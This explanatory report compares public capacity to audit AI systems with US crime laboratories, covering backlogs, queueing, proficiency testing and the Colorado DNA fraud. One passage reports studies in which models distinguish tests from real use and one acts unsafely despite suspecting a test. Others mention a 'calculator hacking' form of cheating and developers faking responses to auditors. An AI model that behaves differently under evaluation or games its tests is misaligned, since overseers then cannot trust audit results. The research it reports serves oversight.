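# Can Public Technical Capacity to Audit AI Systems Keep Pace with Deployment?

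## What public AI auditing is and why crime laboratories are compared with it

Public AI auditing is the independent examination of artificial intelligence (AI) systems by government bodies, or by private auditors working under government rules. Auditors may test a system before its public release to find out what it can do and how it might fail, or investigate why a system already in use caused harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs pre-release tests itself, and the US Commerce Department has its own AI testing centre. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe several new US state laws on private auditors. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028, while California has created an official designation for evaluators without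 requiring any company to use them.

A state's public audit capacity consists of the people, methods, equipment, access and legal powers it has for auditing AI systems. Laws that rely on audits assume that this capacity exists. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on how US government agencies should account for their use of AI, states that "deference to audit requires auditors". It identifies audit units inside the agencies, existing watchdogs such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact as possible sources of auditors, but leaves open where the capacity should ultimately be located.

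An evaluation differs from an audit, though people often use the words as synonyms. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. An audit is an independent assessment of a system or an organisation against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditors who examine a company's records, technologies and claims as well as its models. An audit may therefore include evaluations, but a company that evaluates its own model has not undergone an audit.

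An institute can take part in an AI evaluation without being an independent evaluator. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that independent evaluators must be free to judge and publish without undue influence, able to run and repeat the tests, and able to continue their work over time. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published record shows no model runs by the Kenyan team, so it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

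### Testing systems and investigating incidents

A tester starts with a question chosen in advance, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and sets up the conditions for answering it. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British and American government bodies found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

An investigator starts from a harm or near miss and works backwards to its cause. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigation is still needed after testing, because tests look for failures that someone has anticipated, while real use produces others through new kinds of attack or unplanned uses. To trace a cause, investigators need records of what users typed, what actions an AI agent took, which permissions had changed and who had approved the change. *AI Forensics Across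 White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) is organised around the idea that the same incident can support different conclusions depending on what the investigator may see. An investigator with access to the system's internals and training data can say more about a cause than one who has only its logs, and far more than one who sees only inputs and outputs.

Testing and investigating draw on similar skills but need different legal powers. Testers need a working copy of the model, preferably before release, while investigators need the power to preserve logs and question staff. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies investigate their own incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that no specific rule requires providers of AI systems to report what they found, although developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk face more structured reporting.

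In aviation, airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), without that separation operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. The same worry applies to a state body that tests a model, finds nothing alarming and later has to investigate the model's failure, because it would also be investigating its own judgement.

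### What "keeping pace" means

Three measures show whether a public body keeps pace with the technology it examines: timeliness, coverage and validity.

Timeliness means that results arrive before the decision they are meant to inform. For a new model, that decision is usually its release; after an incident, it may be whether to withdraw the system or what to change in it. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply to the company's first notice, and an explanation of the incident can take much longer.

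Coverage is the share of AI systems and releases that someone examines, and it depends heavily on what is counted. There are few frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but many products and workplaces use them. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Most rules do not provide for an outside examiner. Of the 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Several of the governments the paper covers, including those of the UK, Japan and Nigeria, are building the capacity to evaluate AI systems before requiring companies to undergo evaluation, so a state can have a capable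 testing body without the power to make a company submit to it.

Validity means that the results are right, with a known error rate, which few AI evaluations have. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI show how to obtain one in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often the new model misbehaved. After release, they repeated the count on live traffic. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. That is a large error, but users of the forecast at least know about it. A public body would struggle to repeat the full study because it used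 about 1.3 million private ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from public chat collections were weaker, though still informative.

An organisation can improve on one of these measures by doing worse on another, as crime laboratories have done for years. *Increasing Efficiency in Crime Laboratories*, a 2008 US Justice Department paper, reports that some laboratories limit the cases they accept and others have sent evidence back to the police because they could not finish in time. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 requests a month and can complete 800, so its queue grows by 200 a month. If it refuses 200 a month, the queue stops growing and the delay figures improve, but the laboratory examines no more evidence than before, and the refused requests are never examined.

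AI testers face the same choices. A state body could run a short standard set of tests on every release and learn little about each, or spend months on a single model while others are released unexamined. Developers often make the choice for them. Kalkar and colleagues describe companies that demand results too soon for a confident assessment.

### How crime laboratories work

Forensic science is the use of scientific methods to answer questions in legal cases. Crime laboratories do most of this work for the police. They identify drugs, compare fingerprints and bullets, measure alcohol in blood and build DNA profiles. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023), a census by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, counted 326 public laboratories and multi-site systems in the United States. Federal, state, county and city agencies run them, and the state laboratories receive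 nearly 60 percent of the work.

That work comes from police departments, prosecutors, courts and prisons. In the census, a request is a submission of one or more items from an investigation to one specialised section of a laboratory, so a single burglary can produce a fingerprint request and a DNA request. A request counts as backlogged if the laboratory has not completed it and reported back within 30 days of submission. Turnaround time is the time from receiving a request to reporting its result. The 30-day limit is a statistical convention and does not depend on when a trial begins or whether a suspect is in custody.

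Outsiders check laboratories in two main ways. One is accreditation, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) defines as formal recognition by an independent body that a laboratory meets a standard. The usual standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors look at procedures and technical competence, and they return periodically. In 2020 about 90 percent of American public crime laboratories were accredited in at least one discipline, though not necessarily in every discipline they practised.

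A proficiency test checks an examiner by comparing their result on a sample with the known true answer. In a declared test the examiner knows that the sample is a test, while in a blind test it looks like ordinary casework. Brooks found that 98 percent of laboratories used declared tests and 11 percent used blind ones. Examiners may take more care when they know they are being tested, and laboratories cannot learn from a declared test how they perform on ordinary casework.

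Neither check shows that the method works. A laboratory can have well-trained staff who follow its procedures exactly and still rely on a comparison that cannot tell two suspects apart. The missing evidence, called foundational validity, consists of suitable studies showing that a method gives repeatable, reproducible and accurate results, with a measured error rate.

### Why the comparison is worth making

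Kalkar and colleagues already borrow ideas from forensic science. They want AI evaluators to take proficiency tests, hidden in routine work where feasible, and they suggest using forensic science's "scientific foundation reviews" as a model for checking whether an evaluation method supports the claims people base on it.

Crime laboratories and public AI auditors also both depend on public budgets. Seventy-two percent of the American laboratories in the census received federal grants, and Scott Hummel, the president of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors, warned in the Kiowa County Press of "dire consequences" for many of them if proposed cuts went through. Neither laboratories nor auditors control demand for their services, because police decide how much evidence to collect and AI companies decide how many models to release. Nelson (2010), in *Making Sense of DNA Backlogs*,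 a report for the research arm of the US Justice Department, concluded that laboratory backlogs will persist until the capacity to process samples exceeds demand. Adding staff and faster machines does not clear a backlog if submissions rise just as quickly.

Specialists are scarce in both fields. American crime laboratories had about 1,500 vacancies at the end of 2020, against a workforce of 15,600. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies under evaluation, so hiring raises questions of independence as well as pay. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise, and they would leave most auditing to private firms under public supervision. That would change who employs the auditors but would not by itself increase their number.

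A hospital manager choosing an AI product cannot rerun its safety evaluation, just as a juror cannot rerun a DNA analysis. Both have to trust an expert's report and whatever system exists for catching experts who are wrong. Forensic science has used such systems long enough to leave a record of how well they work.

### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious difference is scale. A blood test provides evidence about one driver, while an evaluation of an AI model can bear on every copy of it, perhaps millions. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing "upstream", at the developer, because an improvement there reaches many products built on the same model. On this view, a small expert body could have a wider effect than any crime laboratory of its size.

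Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding from such a test should apply only to a particular version, use and setting. The same model may sort job applicants in one office and draft emails in another, and only the sorting may call for independent evaluation. How widely a finding applies depends on the question being tested. A finding that a model can write working attack code applies to all its copies, but a finding about fairness in hiring may not hold at another employer.

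AI systems also change faster than forensic methods, which can stay in use for decades, leaving time to study their errors. Williams and colleagues drew their data from four successive releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. At that rate, a yearly audit could miss several models released and replaced since the previous audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust their systems, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

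Unlike a drug sample, a model may behave differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The experiment did not measure whether models act on the difference, and evidence on that is thinner. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. The researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a test where refusing might be correct, then went ahead anyway. Forensic science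 uses blind tests so that examiners don't know they are being tested, but AI testers would have to hide the test from the model they are examining.

Finally, developers control access. A crime laboratory holds the evidence it examines, usually because the police had legal power to seize it. AI companies hold their own models and logs and, as Adan and colleagues note, decide who may examine them and in what form. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how limited access affects an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal workings these could access, how many queries they could make and how much computing capacity they had. Extra queries and computing capacity helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive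 in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access therefore mattered most where the developer was cheating, which is a problem for any auditor who depends on a developer's goodwill. Both experiments used small, purpose-built models, so the figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

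## American crime laboratories and their backlogs

Crime laboratories in the United States rarely have to bargain for access to evidence, but they often take months to examine it. The Bureau of Justice Statistics measured their workload in censuses for 2002, 2005, 2009, 2014 and 2020. Between 2002 and 2020, the laboratories' staff grew by about 42 percent, from 11,000 to 15,600, but their backlog also grew.

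### The census record

The first national figures covered only DNA. *Crime laboratories*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' index of its publications, includes a survey showing that 69 percent of public laboratories had a DNA backlog at the end of 1997. They held at least 6,800 unprocessed cases and 287,000 samples from convicted offenders, intended for the DNA databases that police search for matches with crime scene evidence. The first full census covered 2002 and found that the backlog for all kinds of work grew that year from 290,000 requests to more than 500,000. The bureau's *2005 Census of Public Funded Forensic Crime Labs Report* shows that a typical DNA laboratory's backlog rose from 86 requests to 152 during 2005.

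The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2009* (2012) put the backlog at the end of 2009 at nearly 1.2 million requests. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (Durose, Burch and colleagues, 2016) lowered that figure to 895,500, using a new method for estimating the answers of laboratories that had not replied or had left questions blank, and revised information from the FBI laboratory about its DNA casework. Nearly all of the difference was in biological evidence, which made up about 900,000 requests in the original backlog and 606,000 in the revised one. The backlog in 2014 was 570,100 requests, 36 percent below the revised 2009 figure. Comparing it with the original figure overstates the decline, making it look as if the backlog halved in five years.

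The table below uses the revised figures from Brooks and from Durose and colleagues. Budgets are not adjusted for inflation. "Days of intake" is the backlog divided by the year's requests and multiplied by 365, which gives the number of days it takes for that many new requests to arrive.

| | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 4,020,000 | 3,783,000 | 3,346,000 |
| Requests completed | 3,830,000 | 3,646,000 | 3,218,000 |
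| Backlog at year end | 895,500 | 570,100 | 710,900 |
| Backlog in days of intake | 81 | 55 | 78 |
| Backlog without DNA database samples | 393,000 | 505,300 | 589,900 |
| The same in days of intake | 48 | 64 | 80 |
| Staff | 13,100 | 14,300 | 15,600 |
| Operating budgets | $1.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.0 billion |

The total backlog fell and then rose again, but the fall came entirely from database samples. The FBI held most of these in 2009, after federal legislation expanded DNA collection, and had worked through many of them by 2014. Excluding database samples, the backlog rose by half between 2009 and 2020, while the number of requests fell by a tenth and staff grew by almost a fifth. The backlog figures understate the unfinished work because they leave out requests less than 30 days old.

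Brooks attributes part of the increase in backlogs between 2014 and 2020 to laboratories that suspended operations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Staff fell by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2020, while the number of requests showed no statistically significant change, so the pandemic seems to have reduced capacity more than demand. The census has no backlog figure for 2019, so it does not show how much of the increase came before the pandemic. The pandemic cannot explain the earlier increase in casework backlogs, between 2009 and 2014.

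The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2024 Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (2025) schedules the collection of new national data for March to October 2025 and a report by July 2026, but the Bureau's index still listed no results in August 2026. The new questionnaire collects each laboratory's median turnaround time by discipline, which will measure delay more directly than a count of late requests.

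### How a queue grows

A backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than a laboratory completes them, so even a small shortfall builds up. If a laboratory can complete 1,000 requests a month but receives 1,020, the 2 percent shortfall adds 240 requests to the queue in a year and 1,200 in five years. A new request would then have more than a month's work ahead of it.

A one-off government grant to send all 1,200 requests to a private company would clear the queue, but the laboratory would still receive 1,020 requests a month and complete 1,000, so after another five years it would have 1,200 waiting again. If the government instead paid for enough staff to complete 1,040 a month, the queue would shrink by 20 a month and take five years to clear. A laboratory in this position needs permanent funding to keep up with new requests, as well as temporary funding to clear the old ones.

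A laboratory needs more capacity than average demand requires, because requests arrive irregularly and examiners cannot save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one. The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows how much this matters by treating the laboratory as a single examiner who takes requests in order, with arrivals and examination times varying at random.

Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive each month and μ the number the examiner could complete if always busy. An examination then takes 1/μ months on average, which is called the service time. A new request finds on average L others in the laboratory and has to wait for all of them and then for its own examination, so its average time in the laboratory, W, is (L + 1)/μ. The average number of requests present also equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays, so L = λW. Putting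 the second equation into the first gives μW = λW + 1, and therefore

W = 1/(μ − λ).

If the examiner can complete 100 requests a month and receives 90, the average request spends three days in the laboratory. If 98 arrive, it spends 15 days. A 9 percent increase in requests therefore makes the average stay five times as long, even though each request still takes only 0.3 days to process. At 100 percent of capacity, the queue has no stable average and keeps growing.

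Real laboratories have many examiners and let urgent cases jump the queue, so the formula cannot predict their turnaround in days. Delays still rise steeply as a laboratory approaches full capacity, as they would at an office that tested AI models on request. Examiners' spare hours keep waiting times short, but they look like a waste of money to a legislature setting the budget.

In each of the three census years in the table, laboratories completed about 95 or 96 percent as many requests as they received. Shortfalls of that size, repeated every year, should have increased the backlog by much more than the census recorded. The shortfall in 2020 alone was 128,000 requests, while the backlog grew by only 140,800 over the six years from 2014. Cancellations probably explain part of the difference. Police and prosecutors withdraw requests they no longer need, for example when they close an investigation,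 and those requests leave the queue unexamined.

### Why demand keeps rising

Better technology can lengthen a crime laboratory's backlog. When a DNA method works on smaller or more degraded traces, police have reason to submit evidence that was once useless. In Stateline's July 2025 article *Forensic crime labs are buckling as new technology increases demand*, Scott Hummel of the crime laboratory directors' society says, "As technology gets better, there's an expectation, I think, that labs can do more."

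Annual requests for biological (DNA) casework rose from 260,000 in 2009 to 339,000 in 2020, while total requests to crime laboratories fell. Laboratories completed a third more of this casework in 2020 than in 2009, but its backlog still grew from 103,500 requests to 126,100. Requests for firearms examination grew even faster, by 46 percent between 2014 and 2020, and the backlog almost doubled. The fingerprint backlog fell by 37 percent over the same six years, but requests fell by about as much, so the backlog still equaled nearly three months of intake.

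The census does not record why police made each request, so it cannot show how much of the growth is due to technology. Legislation also adds work. Stateline reports that some states have tightened their drug and drink-driving laws or required laboratories to test more evidence, often without paying for the extra work.

A change of policy can quickly refill a backlog, as happened with the FBI's DNA database samples. *FBI clears 1.8 million sample DNA backlog* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau reduced its 2009 backlog but then built up a far larger one of 1.8 million samples, which it had cleared by September 2026. Immigration enforcement was a large source of new samples. *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* (Kimery, 2026) cites a Georgetown estimate that Immigration and Customs Enforcement submitted nearly 920,000 DNA profiles in 2025, more than the 671,000 database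 requests that all public laboratories received in 2020. The FBI is now expanding its use of Rapid DNA, a fully automated method of producing profiles, including at busy police booking sites. Faster processing should help with the present volume, but it may also encourage agencies to collect more samples.

### Staff, training and Wisconsin's audit

Laboratories cannot quickly fix a staff shortage by hiring. In 2020 American crime laboratories hired about 1,210 people and lost 1,120, which did little to fill their vacancies. New analysts also need long training before they can work alone. In Wisconsin, training typically takes a year for drug analysis or toxicology, 2.3 years for DNA and 3.8 years for trace evidence such as paint and fibres. Experienced analysts have to do some of the teaching, which takes them away from their own cases.

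The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Timeliness of State Crime Laboratories in Analyzing Evidence* (2024) is an unusually detailed study of one state's delays. The auditors found that the median turnaround time rose from 39 days for work begun in fiscal year 2019–20 to 58 days three years later. The number of assignments, the state's term for individual analyses, fell by 13 percent over the same period. The laboratories had encouraged police to send fewer items and choose those most likely to help solve a crime.

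The vacancy rate among analysts at Wisconsin's state crime laboratories rose from 2.6 percent in July 2019 to 9.5 percent in July 2023. The state Department of Justice, which runs them, blamed resignations, a hiring freeze early in the pandemic and failed recruitment. It also struggled to keep senior analysts because other states and the local biotechnology industry paid more. Losing one person can severely slow a small unit. Median turnaround for trace evidence rose from about 30 days to 102, partly because the unit had shrunk from two analysts to one.

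Staffing explains only part of the delay. Senior and advanced analysts spent only 3 percent fewer hours analysing evidence in 2022–23 than in 2019–20, and there were fewer assignments to analyse. The average time per assignment therefore rose from about 9.6 hours to 10.7. The department told the auditors that new technologies gave more accurate results but took longer, although it had no written record of how much longer. Another likely reason is that DNA work, which is slow, made up a larger share of the total. Court appearances rose from 1.9 to 3 percent of analysts' time as judges caught up with trials postponed during the pandemic.

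Attorney General Josh Kaul, who heads the department, replied that much of the increase coincided with the pandemic and that the "glaring" need was for more staff. The timing partly supports him, since the median had already reached 57 days in 2020–21, but the auditors pointed out that it was no lower two years later. Kaul's department had asked for 16 new positions in the 2023–25 budget and received three, all for toxicologists. It used these to keep three toxicologists whose salaries had come from temporary federal pandemic funds, so the new positions added no one. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice, the next state budget added no positions. Eric Toney, a Republican who has run against Kaul, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the laboratories had more resources than under Kaul's predecessor and that Kaul was trying to "pass the buck".

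The median of 58 days understates the delay because it covers only the assignments that the laboratories had finished by November 2023, which leaves out some of the slowest. The laboratories completed 48.8 percent of all assignments created in 2022–23 within 60 days, which implies a median just above the department's 60-day goal. The department also starts counting only when it creates an assignment, and for about one assignment in twelve it did so 30 days or more after the evidence arrived. Sometimes there was a good reason, such as a police request to hold the evidence.

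States start measuring turnaround time at different points, so comparisons between them are unreliable. Michigan starts when the evidence reaches the specialised unit. *Project FORESIGHT Annual Report, 2024-2025* (Speaker, 2026), which compares laboratories that volunteer their data, gives two turnaround times, one measured from the first item submitted and one from the last.

### Triage and sexual assault kits

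Wisconsin's crime laboratories cannot examine all evidence promptly, so they give priority to evidence with a scheduled court date. Of 90 judges who answered the auditors' question, 65 said they had scheduled at least one court date in 2023 to move an analysis up the queue. This gets those judges a faster result, but other evidence waits longer because the laboratories' capacity hasn't changed. One sheriff complained that evidence sat untouched because it had no court date, when police needed the result to decide whether they had a case.

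The same problem arises with sexual assault kits, which hold the swabs and other evidence that medical staff collect from a victim's body. Oregon's state laboratory stopped all DNA analysis for property crimes in January 2025 until it could clear its backlog of kits, and 474 were still waiting in June. Tennessee also gave its kits priority over non-violent cases. Mike Lyttle, who helps run Tennessee's laboratories, told Stateline that this has a drawback, because DNA from a burglary can identify someone before they commit a more serious crime.

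National figures on sexual assault kits are poor. The census by Durose and colleagues found about 9,000 late requests to test sexual assault evidence at the end of 2014, but only 128 laboratories supplied a number. It also leaves out kits that police have stored but not submitted to a laboratory. A laboratory's backlog can therefore rise sharply when a state orders police to send in their old kits, even though crime has not increased and more victims will eventually get a result.

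Private laboratories can take some of the work, but a state laboratory still has to check their results. Wisconsin sent 532 kits to a private company over four years. For the 146 resulting assignments with turnaround data, the median time from when the evidence arrived to when the process ended was 292 days. Kaul said these kits came from cases that prosecutors had decided not to pursue, so none was needed for a pending trial. But the department's annual reports left out the months the kits spent with the company, which made the department's DNA turnaround look shorter.

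### Federal backlog grants

The federal government has two main programmes for state and local laboratories. The Debbie Smith DNA Backlog Grant Program pays for processing DNA evidence, including sexual assault kits, and for expanding the national DNA database. Congress gave it $130 million in 2023 and $120 million in each of the next two years. The smaller Paul Coverdell programme helps laboratories replace equipment, train staff and reduce backlogs in any discipline.

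The backlog persists despite this money. In September 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress reintroduced a bill to address what Congressman Emanuel Cleaver's *Reps. Cleaver and Wagner Introduce Backlog Justice Act of 2026* (2026) calls "the national backlog of untested sexual assault kits". A continuing backlog does not prove that the grants failed, because it might have been larger without them. The queue model predicts a continuing backlog when grants pay for old cases while new ones arrive faster than laboratories can complete them.

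President Donald Trump's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the Coverdell programme from $35 million to $10 million and held the Debbie Smith programme at $120 million. Congress sets the final amounts and often changes such proposals. The proposed cut equals only about 1.3 percent of the laboratories' combined operating budgets in 2020, but a small loss of capacity can greatly lengthen delays when a laboratory is nearly full. If the examiner in the earlier example receives 98 requests a month and capacity falls from 100 to 98.7, the average time a request spends in the laboratory rises from 15 days to about 43. An actual cut would fall unevenly and take time to affect casework, since much of the Coverdell money goes on equipment and training.

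### Laboratories that reduced their backlogs

Some laboratories have caught up. The Arkansas State Crime Laboratory announced in the summer of 2026 that it was processing mobile phones and similar devices as they arrived, after years in which police had waited several months. Forensic's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* credits more staff and changes in workflow. On 18 June, every device there had been assigned to an examiner, and none had arrived before March. This is an improvement, but a device from early March would have been there for more than three months, and the national census would count it as backlogged.

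Nashville's DNA unit, now fully staffed, expects to clear its sexual assault kits by the end of 2026 and, starting in 2027, to process new ones as they arrive, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville's Forensic DNA Unit Fully Staffed* (2026). In Colorado, which had sent more than 1,000 kits to private laboratories, the average turnaround for kits was 570 days in June 2025. A year later, Metzger's *Colorado's rape kit backlog is improving, but falling months behind schedule* (2026) reported an average of 185 days.

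Even a fairly small new laboratory can take years to open. *New DNA testing lab now open in Wake County* (Holmes and Ochoa, 2026) reports that the North Carolina county secured the money for a $1.5 million DNA laboratory in 2022 and opened it in July 2026. If a county plans for today's caseload, demand may have grown by the time the building opens.

Connecticut has the most impressive record. Its state laboratory had its accreditation suspended in 2011 and then built up a backlog of 12,000 cases. In 2013, some results took two and a half years. By 2025 the average turnaround across all disciplines was 20 days, with averages of about 27 days for DNA and 35 for firearms. The laboratory had also earned a perfect accreditation score three years in a row, so there is no sign that it became faster by relaxing its procedures. Its director, Guy Vallaro, gives much of the credit to his staff. Stateline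 does not report how many people the state added or what the recovery cost, which other states would need to know.

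## Colorado and Houston: errors in accredited laboratories and how they were found

In September 2023 an intern at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, which runs four accredited crime laboratories, noticed a missing number in an old DNA case. The bureau then discovered that Yvonne "Missy" Woods, one of its most productive analysts, had been deleting and altering data since at least 2008. Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to perjury, forgery, cybercrime and attempting to influence a public servant. On 8 September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026).

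Houston's police laboratory had to stop DNA testing in 2002 amid a scandal. The city later moved forensic work out of the police department, and the new laboratory began mixing tests disguised as ordinary cases into its analysts' work.

### How Woods's deletions came to light

Early in a DNA analysis, an instrument measures how much DNA a sample contains and how much of it is male. It copies the DNA in repeated cycles, records how many cycles pass before the signal reaches a set level, and calculates the quantity from that count, so a sample with a count must also have a quantity. According to *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024), the bureau's internal affairs report on Woods, the intern was compiling old measurements for a study of swabs from sexual assault kits when she found a 2018 sample with a count for male DNA but no quantity. A supervisor asked for Woods's other spreadsheets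 to be checked, and within ten days the bureau knew of more than 30 suspect cases. By January 2024 it had found 224 anomalies affecting 652 cases.

The bureau eventually reviewed all of the roughly 10,800 cases Woods had worked on in 29 years. According to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing* (2026), it concluded that her misconduct had affected about 1,000. In some cases Woods deleted data and wrongly reported that a sample contained no male DNA, which in a sexual assault case can end the search for a suspect. In others she skipped further tests that the results called for. The bureau also suspected tampering with reagent blanks, which contain only the laboratory's chemicals, so any DNA in them indicates contamination. According to an arrest affidavit, Woods told investigators that she had changed data to finish cases more quickly.

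Colleagues had raised concerns long before the intern did. One questioned Woods's testing in 2014. In July 2018, during the routine technical review of her work, another analyst compared her figures with data taken directly from the instrument and saw that she had deleted some values. Managers took Woods off casework, but she was back by November and could work overtime again in December. A quality review of the incident ended in June 2021, after the reviewer read the documents, met Woods and confirmed with a supervisor that nothing similar had happened since.

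That assurance was wrong, and the bureau could have checked it. The gaps that revealed the problem were in Woods's own spreadsheets, and the intern found one without looking for misconduct. Managers already knew in 2018 that Woods had deleted data, and the bureau could have run the search then that found more than 30 cases in 2023.

Woods's output was another possible warning. She averaged about 370 cases a year, whereas the bureau now expects 90 to 100 from each DNA scientist. The comparison is rough because she worked a lot of overtime and many of the older cases may have been simpler. Hassenstab records that other scientists believed she cut corners to be a top producer, while managers considered her reliable and gave her complex cases.

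The courts are still dealing with the results. Michael Clark left prison in 2025 after a court overturned his murder conviction, although prosecutors said they would try him again. In two other homicide cases, prosecutors accepted plea deals with shorter sentences because they feared that Woods's involvement would lead to acquittals. State officials have said the response could cost more than $11 million. ABC News' *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (2026) reports that when Woods pleaded guilty, the bureau called her actions intentional criminal fraud that did not reflect its practices. But the bureau itself had decided to put her back on casework in 2018.

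### How re-examining old cases delayed new ones

The bureau had to review Woods's results to find out which were unsafe, and only the scientists who tested new evidence were qualified to do that. In November and December 2023 it moved most of its DNA scientists to the review. Throughout 2024 the review took about half of their time, and it also delayed the training of new analysts.

Delays had been growing before anyone knew about Woods. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor reports that DNA turnaround was 145 days in mid-2022, when the bureau had 17 trained DNA scientists and had just begun to hire more. Two experienced scientists then resigned and seven took extended leave. By mid-2023, still before the discovery, turnaround had reached 281 days. The scandal can explain much of the next increase, to 527 days by February 2025. At that point 2,448 DNA cases were waiting, and 1,462 of them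 involved sexual assault.

The February 2025 estimate for sexual assault cases was 560 days. The bureau's estimates are the 80th percentile for recently completed cases, so one in five of those cases had taken longer. The bureau began reporting averages only in June 2025, when the average for sexual assault cases was 450 days. Metzger's figure of 570 days for that month is probably the 80th percentile. By January 2026 the average had fallen to 190 days, still more than three times the 60-day goal the legislature had set the year before.

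Most of the improvement came from private laboratories. The legislature had provided about $3 million for retesting Woods's cases, but the bureau received few requests, so it got permission to spend the money on waiting sexual assault cases at about $2,000 each. Private laboratories had completed 1,304 of these by the end of 2025. They cannot enter profiles in the national DNA database, so the bureau had to take seven of its own scientists off casework for most of the year to check and upload the results. At about 100 cases a year each, those seven might have completed up to 700 cases, so the net gain may have been little more than 600.

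The retesting money can no longer be spent on retesting. A 2025 law required prosecutors to notify the defendants in Woods's cases, some of whom may ask for new tests. The bureau expects fewer than half of the roughly 1,000 affected cases to need retesting, but even 400 would occupy four scientists for a year.

New staff could not fill the gap quickly. A recruit needs about two years of training before working independently on every stage of a DNA case, and even an experienced recruit usually needs about one. In February 2025 the bureau had 16 DNA scientists doing casework and 15 in training. It plans to have 31 on its general caseload by late 2027, plus eight for car thefts. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor calculates that if a tenth of the 31 leave each year, trainees will fill about six posts at any time, and the laboratories will have about a fifth less capacity than they would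 if all 31 were fully trained.

Police may also send more cases as the service improves. They sent the bureau an average of 247 DNA cases a month in 2023 but only about 180 in 2025, apparently in part because they had given up waiting and turned to local laboratories. The bureau expected to complete at most about 217 a month in 2026. If police sent cases at the 2023 rate, the queue would grow again by about 30 cases a month.

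### The two outside audits

Colorado's Department of Public Safety, the bureau's parent agency, hired the consulting firm Forward Resolutions to examine the laboratories' management. The firm's *Forensic Services Audit and Assessment Report* (2025) draws on interviews with 136 staff and 29 outsiders who deal with the laboratories, and makes 52 recommendations. Its mildly worded executive summary describes the laboratories as "not an outlier" by national standards. Since a serious fraud had gone on there for years, laboratories in other states may be vulnerable too.

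The firm was harsher about the previous managers. Denver7's *Third-party report sheds light on CBI lab mismanagement, offers 50+ recommendations* quotes the firm's criticism of their "singular focus on productivity", and The Denver Gazette's *Report outlines ‘autocratic, punitive’ culture at Colorado Bureau of Investigations* reports that they had ignored internal allegations of misconduct. Forensic Magazine's *Report Offers Recommendations in Wake of CBI DNA Scandal* says that they heavily emphasized meeting casework targets and delivering results quickly. This fits Woods's own explanation for changing data, but it does not prove that the targets caused her to do it, since her colleagues worked under the same managers.

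Scientists were still under pressure to produce when the state auditors visited. Some said they had quotas, while others considered the same numbers loose goals. Several felt pressed to complete more work than was reasonable. Managers said quality came first, but they had no written guidance on how to balance quality against reducing the backlog. They agreed to write that guidance by June 2026. Each laboratory manager supervised between 9 and 13 people and also had to review their reports.

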